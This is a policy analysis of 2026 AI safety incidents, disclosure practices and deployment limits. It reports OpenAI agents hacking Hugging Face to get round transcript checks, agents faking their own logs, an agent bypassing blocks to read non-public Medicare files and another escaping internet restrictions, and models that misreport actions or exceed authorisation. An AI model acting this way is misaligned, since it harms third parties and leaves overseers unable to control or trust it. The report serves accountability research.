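The details of Hugging Face's timeline come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) compares the documents and finds OpenAI's 37-page report notably less technical. OpenAI also left out the prompt its staff had given the agents. Publishing it would help other developers avoid the same mistake.

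METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, because the agents thought it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Press accounts had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but according to Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), they had a way to produce an answer to any task within four hours.

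Hundreds of agents attacked a real company to get round a check that OpenAI had not set up. They could simply have submitted their answers. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because a fault in the test made their task impossible. OpenAI's account also discusses how impossible tasks encourage this behaviour, but the transcripts show much more clearly that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway.

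METR found that agents had tried to falsify their own records, which is the finding most relevant to future investigations. About 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries. All of these were obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out having missed more skilful ones. An outside investigator who relies on a company's logs therefore has to consider whether either the company or the model has altered them.

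OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It agreed to seven questions, including one it had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were not to assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI had responded properly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. Its private copy had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but the public version could include only 30. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

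The company was more generous in other ways. It had planned a two-day visit but twice invited the investigators back, for six days in all, and gave them a much larger set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the first. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. To check how complete the evidence was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most of the transcripts were missing small pieces, so they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of that activity.

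The investigators still had to use AI to read most of the material, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They describe their AI assistants as often unreliable. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

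The biggest gap is that METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when. They didn't see the technical report before publication, and confirming it was outside their remit. CrowdStrike, a security company, validated some key findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had hired it. Hugging Face's records confirm when the attack happened but can't show who saw an alert in June. The public therefore mainly has OpenAI's word on what its staff knew, which matters most in judging its disclosure. The account is easier to believe because it is unflattering. A company inventing a story would probably leave out an alert that its staff had looked into and let pass.

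The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review future investigations into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. METR could do neither at OpenAI, which had locked away the main model after the attack.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI faced a harder choice over Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, because nobody else had noticed the incident. An internal agent was researching medical spending when a statistics website blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the blocks and read files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access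 to patients' records. The Australian government called the impact relatively minor.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the best record of what happened next, almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. Four weeks later it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the website offline that evening.

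Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed contacting those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. But the agency didn't need all the facts to take the website offline. The site stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded that its agent could break in, and other people could have used the same flaw during that time.

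Kwon apologised and accepted the point. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would in future tell affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

OpenAI was only partly responsible for the remaining delay. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Governments can find these incidents embarrassing too, so telling an affected party doesn't guarantee that the public will hear promptly.

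The Medicare email is in one respect better evidence of honesty than the Hugging Face announcement, because OpenAI could probably have hidden the breach. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. However, OpenAI waited a month to send the email, which weakens this evidence somewhat.

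### OpenAI's disclosure rules

On 16 September, 11 days after admitting that it had not disclosed the wiki episode, OpenAI published six more cases and a procedure for reporting future ones. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. In the new cases, models hid mistakes from users, invented figures, used a login key they had found online, and uploaded files to public websites without asking.

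Under the procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to review. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer.

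The deadlines are therefore strictest for the incidents that affect outsiders least. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would probably both have gone into the slow category. The Medicare breach's category mattered a good deal to the Australian government, and an Australian official asked about it in an email on 18 September.

OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident. It plans to favour cases that reveal something new about how models misbehave or where safeguards fail, which suits researchers. Someone trying to judge the company would also want the repeat cases, because repeated failures of the same kind suggest that the fix didn't work. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

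### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled people about safety, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing was a public nuisance.

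Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement carried in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Other reports describe these incidents differently. Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, refers to at least 80 other cyber incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

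OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the new disclosure framework in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. Other companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI's if its statements were misleading, but they affect whether the case is evidence of a problem specific to OpenAI.

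The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each reported incident as one violation, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000 across the two named OpenAI entities. OpenAI says it spends more than that every day searching its records for misbehaving agents. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, and the orders could matter much more than the penalties.

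Developers will probably notice that the suit uses what OpenAI disclosed. Besides the 80 cases, it cites the company's reports that agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. It also says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI lacks transparency. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to look less carefully for failures. But without any enforcement, harmed companies and the public would have only the developer's promises. Hugging Face would also have disclosed the July attack anyway.

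### Why a count of incidents misleads

The number of failures a company reports depends on how many it has, how many of those it detects and how many it publishes. Two developers that publish everything they find can still report different numbers, because one may have more failures or detect a larger share of them.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 200 | 500 |
| Share it detects | 60% | 10% |
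| Failures it reports | 120 | 50 |

A has 60% fewer failures than B but reports more than twice as many. B would have to detect at least 24% of its failures to match A's count. The two columns could also describe one company before (B) and after (A) it improved. Its failures would have fallen from 500 to 200 while its published count rose from 50 to 120.

Something like this could be happening at OpenAI. The week before the Australian hearing, the company said it was using about 7,000 graphics processors to search some 50 petabytes of data, and it is examining agents' activity back to November 2025. It found the Medicare breach only because of this search. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations. The many disclosures since August are good evidence that OpenAI is looking, but they don't show that its models have become worse, or are worse than those of a company that hasn't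 looked as hard. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving the country's government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

The published totals count different things. California's 80 are occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents, while the 100 are organisations it notified. METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, including some in which agents faked results without leaving their test environment. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident or as 700 misbehaving agents. OpenAI cautioned that its six September cases do not measure how often its models misbehave (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

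Counts would be more useful if somebody measured each company's detection rate. An outside evaluator could secretly plant 50 harmless imitation failures in each company's systems and see how many its monitors caught. If A caught 30 and B caught 5, dividing the published counts by those rates would give estimates of 200 and 500 real failures. With only 50 trials, the estimates would be rough, with ranges of about 170 to 260 for A and 230 to 1,150 for B, but they would still rank the two companies correctly, which the raw counts do not. The planted failures would have to resemble real ones, since a monitor that catches clumsy imitations might miss a skilful agent.

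Outsiders can also look at who finds the failures. As a developer improves its monitoring, it should more often be the first to discover its own incidents and tell the people affected. In 2026 Hugging Face detected the attack on itself before OpenAI did, and outside researchers publicised the wiki posts. Outsiders can learn more about OpenAI's monitoring and candour from those two facts than from the figure of 80.

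### What aviation does about near misses

In December 1974, after a misunderstanding, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of near misses and mistakes to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, then shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents get no such protection, and a separate public body investigates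 accidents.

The system's managers warn against using its voluntary reports to calculate how often something happens. The reports are meant to reveal hazards, and an increase in them may simply mean that more people trust the system.

AI developers could divide incidents in a similar way. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet through the shared software store and failed. A confidential report of that near miss could have warned other developers two months before the Hugging Face attack without embarrassing OpenAI. The attack itself harmed another company, so it resembles an accident and deserves a public investigation.

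Confidentiality would be harder in AI, though. A report about a confusing chart could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and competitors could often guess which one had a problem. A developer might also rush to report a failure just to escape punishment for it. Aviation's reporting system limits that tactic by excluding accidents and crimes, and a reporting system for AI would need a similar exclusion.

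### Outsiders who report flaws

The researchers who found the wiki posts worked from public pages. Many other flaws appear only when someone deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, which a developer's terms of service may forbid. A researcher who finds a serious weakness could then lose their account or be sued for reporting it.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes two protections. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a developer's promise not to sue people who research flaws in good faith and disclose them responsibly. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts, which would stop their research even without a lawsuit. Criminals might claim to be researchers, so somebody has to decide who qualifies. Developers have an interest in excluding their critics, so an independent body could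 do the vetting instead.

Hugging Face had a related problem while it was under attack. Its staff tried to analyse the attackers' records with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own computers. METR and Redwood ran into similar filters during their investigation until OpenAI turned the filters off. OpenAI could easily do that for investigators it had invited, but someone who finds a flaw uninvited has no such arrangement. The developer may also be least interested in helping when the finding is embarrassing.

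### Legal duties to report

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but not outside researchers.

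The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

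The Medicare breach probably falls outside all of these. The Hugging Face attack is more debatable. Nobody was hurt, but agents got round OpenAI's controls and tried to falsify records during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception. The developer is the first to judge whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Even with a broader definition, SB 53 would require a report to the state, not to the victim. If the Medicare breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But a confidential report to officials in California would not have taken the website offline, and the public might not have heard about the breach either. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services is to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

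Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. A rule based on the Medicare case would require developers to warn a system's owner within a day or two of when staff first have good reason to suspect that their model entered it, even if their information is incomplete. They could publish once the owner had fixed the flaw, with a time limit so that neither side could postpone publication indefinitely. Some early warnings would be false alarms, but checking one would usually take the recipient a few hours, while OpenAI's wait left a flawed government website online for more than a month.

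## The record on deployment limits: who can stop or restrict a release

A deployment limit is supposed to work before a model does something wrong, whereas a duty to warn victims takes effect only afterward. A pause in training delays the release and stops the company from using the model in the meantime, though it isn't strictly a deployment limit.

In 2026, almost all the limits that held back leading models could be lifted by the developer alone, because they were its own decisions or came from its own safety framework. External limits, which need an outside body's agreement or come from the law, were rare.

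| Limit | When it applied | Who could lift it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | From 12 June | US government | Paying subscribers had Fable 5 back by 12 July |
| Pause in training OpenAI's next models for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | OpenAI | Training resumed under new controls |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI | The run restarted |
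| Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities | From its release on 3 September | OpenAI | OpenAI planned to admit more people who defend computer systems |
| Pause in training and using OpenAI's most capable models | Late September | OpenAI | Work resumed on 1 October |
| No release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | OpenAI | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| No live internet access during OpenAI's frontier training | From 1 October | OpenAI | Still in force in late October |

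### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this as a temporary slowdown, and smaller training runs continued. Work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

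OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Monitoring is a more serious expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power a monitored model uses, for as long as the monitoring continues. A careful developer would want much of that monitoring anyway, while a careless one would rather use the computing power for products. The cost therefore meets Spence's condition for a useful signal, except that outsiders can't check the 20% estimate.

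The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system again to look for others. OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model involved, which meant giving up what it had already spent on that training.

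OpenAI had said in August that staff were expected to pause an activity if they received a highest-priority alert and couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was false. In the same incident, in September, the run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If this alert had the highest priority, they stopped the run about two hours late.

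The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's figure of 11 days. An 11-day pause ending on 1 October would have begun on 20 September, the date of the incident, when OpenAI had stopped only the affected run. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company decided on the wider halt on Friday 25 September. By that account, most of the paused work stopped for about six days.

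OpenAI announced the pause immediately but did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened. By then it had used teams of its own agents to attack its defences. They found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI said it had repaired. The company reported no route that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it, but harder routes may exist. The published accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), do not mention any outsider confirming that OpenAI had met its conditions.

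OpenAI resumed training without access to the live internet. It gives its models stored copies of web pages instead, and says this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe those safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't predict when the limit should end, and couldn't show that OpenAI had ended it too early.

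Anthropic made similar changes with less publicity. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so the pause did not delay its products for long. In October it began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

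The September pause is probably better evidence of care than the August one. In August OpenAI had just attacked another company, and even a careless developer would have found it hard to carry on as normal. The September incident did far less damage, although OpenAI was already under heavy pressure over its agents. Neither pause shows what the company would do if being careful meant stopping for six months.

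### One model withheld, another released

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model had sometimes misreported its actions, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

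A company gives up more by withholding a finished flagship model than by pausing an experiment. OpenAI withheld an expected product shortly before its annual developer conference and publicly acknowledged that the model ignored instructions and misdescribed its work. But customers dislike those faults too, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision. The decision would be stronger evidence that OpenAI puts safety ahead of sales if paying customers would never have noticed the fault, as with a weakness useful only to bioterrorists.

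Within days OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that it approached the performance of Astra, the flagship already on sale, at about one-fifth of the standard price. The release probably reduced what OpenAI lost by withholding the new flagship, since many customers could still get an improved model.

Releasing Sol wasn't necessarily inconsistent, because it may have passed tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. The published rates allow only part of the comparison.

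| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a safety stress test while using a computer | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Tried to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

The last column appears to describe the Astra that was already on sale. GPT-6.1 Sol was much safer than the model it replaced, but it still tried to get round a warning in 23.5% of tests. To judge whether OpenAI held both new models to the same standard, outsiders would need the withheld model's rates on these tests and the rate that OpenAI considered acceptable. If the withheld model had tried to get round a warning in 20% of tests, for example, OpenAI would have to explain why it released GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

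OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after withholding its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI's customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship than they would have with an October launch. The delay was tolerable, though it mattered in a business where rivals release models every few weeks.

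### Limits in a company's own framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules, has a "Critical" level for models that can break into many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that its Astra model might have reached this level, which the company had concluded only the night before. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

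On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating but said the company's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later. In one set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors would check for requests it failed to refuse. Only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first, before OpenAI extended access to more people who defend computer systems. OpenAI warned ordinary customers that the new checks might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

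The framework delayed a valuable product by a little under four weeks, if the count starts on 7 August, and led OpenAI to sell a more restricted version. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran much of the testing, judged whether its safeguards were good enough and chose the release date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's August announcement that it would also revise the framework. A revision could well make the rules stricter, since the old ones paid too little attention to what models do during training. Still, a rule gives outsiders limited assurance if the company it binds can change it.

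In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Axios describes the old commitment as a promise to pause training if a powerful model's capabilities "surpassed the company's ability to control them". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

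The old condition depended only on Anthropic's model and its safeguards. The new one also depends on how Anthropic compares with other developers, and Anthropic makes that judgment itself. If every developer adopted the new condition, it could restrict only the leader, and it would restrict no one in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Transformer headlined its report on Anthropic's policy change *The end of voluntary pauses*, which turned out to be too pessimistic about short pauses. Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training without a binding promise to do so. Changing the policy publicly was more honest than leaving in place a pledge Anthropic no longer intended to honour. But outsiders who had trusted the company because of the pledge were right to trust it less afterwards, since it had shown it would drop the pledge when keeping it looked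 likely to hurt the company.

### The competition argument

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while the others carried on, the world could end up in more danger than if that developer had kept going. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would fall behind, leaving it with less money for safety research and less influence over the rest of the industry.

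Whether this is right depends on how likely a pause is to let a worse company take the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's next model carries a 1% risk of disaster, and that a pause would cut this to 0.5%. If a rival overtakes it during the pause, the rival's model sets the pace instead, with a risk of 3%. If *p* is the chance of being overtaken, the expected risk after a pause is

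0.5% × (1 − p) + 3% × p = 0.5% + 2.5% × p.

This is below 1% as long as *p* is less than 20%. Under these assumptions, the company should pause for two weeks if that gives a rival a 5% chance of overtaking it, but not for a year if that gives the rival a 50% chance. The argument can justify refusing a long unilateral pause, but not every pause. OpenAI doesn't appear to have lost its position near the front because of the short pauses in 2026.

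The argument also has a weakness as evidence, because every developer can use it, including a careless one. If each sincerely believes that its rivals are less careful, all of them will keep going for the sake of safety. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, briefed reporters on the August pause, he also spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar developments elsewhere.

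A company can make its limit conditional on what rivals do. It could promise, for example, not to release a model above a certain capability as long as three named competitors accept the same limit and an outside body confirms that all four are keeping to it. If a competitor refuses or cheats, the others are free to exceed the limit. This removes most of the disadvantage of stopping alone, and outsiders can judge rivals' conduct more easily than a company's private estimate of its lead.

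A company that promises to accept limits if its rivals do too risks little if it expects them to refuse, so the promise is weak evidence at first. It becomes more convincing if the company helps bring the condition about, for instance by letting inspectors in before its competitors do. The promise also needs a way to catch cheating. Companies could start with a limit on releases, because a public release is much easier to see than a secret training run. But that would not prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

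The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the main competitors, both called for a slower pace in September. Governments would probably have to help, because a deal among a few American companies would not cover Chinese developers. President Trump agreed with President Xi that month to share information on the dangers of AI, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

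### Limits that need someone else's agreement

Very few deployment limits in 2026 required an outsider's consent to lift. The evaluators who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI could criticise the companies' models and safeguards, but none of the published terms gave them power to block a release. The White House Accord doesn't give its outside auditors that power either.

Governments had some informal influence over releases. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners and said the US government had requested this. When OpenAI delayed Astra, it had already made the decision when the government heard about it; a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration. The Sol case comes closer to an agreed limit, but a company may be free to stop following an informal request, and the public doesn't know what would have happened if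 OpenAI had refused.

A contract could create a real limit of this kind. For example, a developer's insurance policy might end if the developer released a model before a named evaluator had confirmed that the safeguards worked. The developer could still release the model, but it would lose its insurance and probably have to explain why to its customers. This would be more useful than a promise to consult evaluators, because outsiders would know in advance whose approval the developer needed to stay insured and what it would lose by releasing without it.

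### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 soon after its June launch because of a US government order, not out of voluntary restraint. On 12 June, citing national security powers, the government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

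The reason is less certain. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the method had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. It had said at launch that someone would probably defeat the safeguards eventually. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share.

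The suspension is the clearest case in 2026 of an external limit that applied even though it was costly. It removed a commercial model that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it an escalation in the use of export controls. But the suspension is very weak evidence that Anthropic is careful, because a careless company would probably obey a legal order too.

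The suspension order is also weak evidence about the model, because officials did not publish the problem or a test for lifting the suspension. Without that information, the public cannot judge whether the developer has fixed the problem. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new frontier releases.

Anthropic and the government had also clashed before the June order. In February the company refused to give the government a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which prevented the Defense Department and its partners from using its products. This doesn't prove that the June order had an improper motive, but the public can't rule one out if officials don't give their reasons.

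We can learn more about Anthropic from its February refusal to lift restrictions on use than from the June suspension. The company could have lifted the restrictions, and a powerful customer wanted it to, but it refused and lost business. That is good evidence that Anthropic will keep this kind of promise under pressure, but much weaker evidence about whether it would delay a model for safety reasons, since the two decisions involve different dangers and rivals.

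### What the laws can stop

Most of the new AI laws make developers disclose things, and few let an official stop a release.

| Law | Can it stop a release? | Main effect on developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes. The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Access for official evaluations; fines | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No direct power to block | Yearly independent audits | Audits from January 2028 |
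| New York's RAISE Act | No direct power to block | Published safety frameworks; incident reports | From 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | No direct power to block | Published safety frameworks; incident reports; fines | Since January 2026 |

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are the strongest of these. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious problem, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

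But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so officials would usually be acting after people had started using it. Withdrawal works much better for a model that runs on the company's own computers than for one whose weights people have already downloaded. The powers date only from August, so developers have had little time to find out how willing the Commission is to use them.

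New York's legislature came closer to a ban in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with the governor removed this ban and left mainly duties to publish and report. Outsiders will learn more about developers under the final law, but it does not specify when a developer must withhold a model.

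Two other California bills were meant to make outside scrutiny more reliable. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither proposal would have prevented a developer from releasing an uncertified or unaudited model.

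Federal bills such as the FRONTIER Act bind nobody unless Congress passes them. In August, lawmakers were also stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

Laws that only require companies to provide information can still lead to limits on deployment. An Illinois audit might find that a company had ignored its own framework, and a customer or court could act on that. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is asking a judge to order changes at the company. But these processes are slow compared with the weeks between releases.

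### What support for regulation is worth

A company's support for a binding rule seems like good evidence of care, because the company is asking for limits on its own freedom. In its statement on Fable, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory incident reports.

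The usual objection is that companies back the rules that suit them. A large developer can afford lawyers and auditors that a small competitor can't, or may prefer one mild national law to several strict state ones. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and that law largely required companies to publish the kind of framework Anthropic already had, so complying was easier for Anthropic than for a competitor without one. The objection is weaker for Illinois's audit requirement, because that law exempts small competitors.

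In its statement on Fable, Anthropic supports a power to block releases but opposes the use of a similar power against its own model. The company may be objecting on principle to a secret process, or it may support the power only in the abstract. Outsiders could learn which is closer to the truth by watching whether Anthropic backs a specific bill that would let officials stop a model like Fable after a fair hearing.

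A company's position on a specific rule is better evidence of whether it is careful than its general attitude to regulation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones would say they favour a power to block unsafe models. If a developer initially has a 50% chance of being careful, such a statement raises that chance to only about 55%. If 40% of careful developers but only 10% of careless ones would support a rule that would have delayed their own last release, that support raises it to 80%. Whatever the true numbers, the second kind of support is plainly harder for a careless company to give. Opposition is harder to interpret, since a careful developer may oppose a badly written rule. The changes a company privately asks legislators to make are also useful evidence, because they may differ from what it says in public.

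### Permission for a use rather than a model

The suspension of Fable 5 stopped all use of the model, including translation and the summarising of letters. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that permission should instead cover a specific use in a specific setting. Their main reason is that a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer on one complex problem.

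The paper also argues against making permission depend on whether scientists can explain a model's inner workings. Patients let surgeons operate without a theory of how a surgeon's brain reaches decisions. They rely on exams, supervised practice, records of results and a procedure for taking away the licence. Konrad and colleagues want six similar conditions for AI in sensitive settings:

- The permission covers a defined use.
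- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- Someone monitors the results after release.
- A named organisation is responsible.
- People affected by a decision can challenge it.
- There are triggers, set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing the permission.

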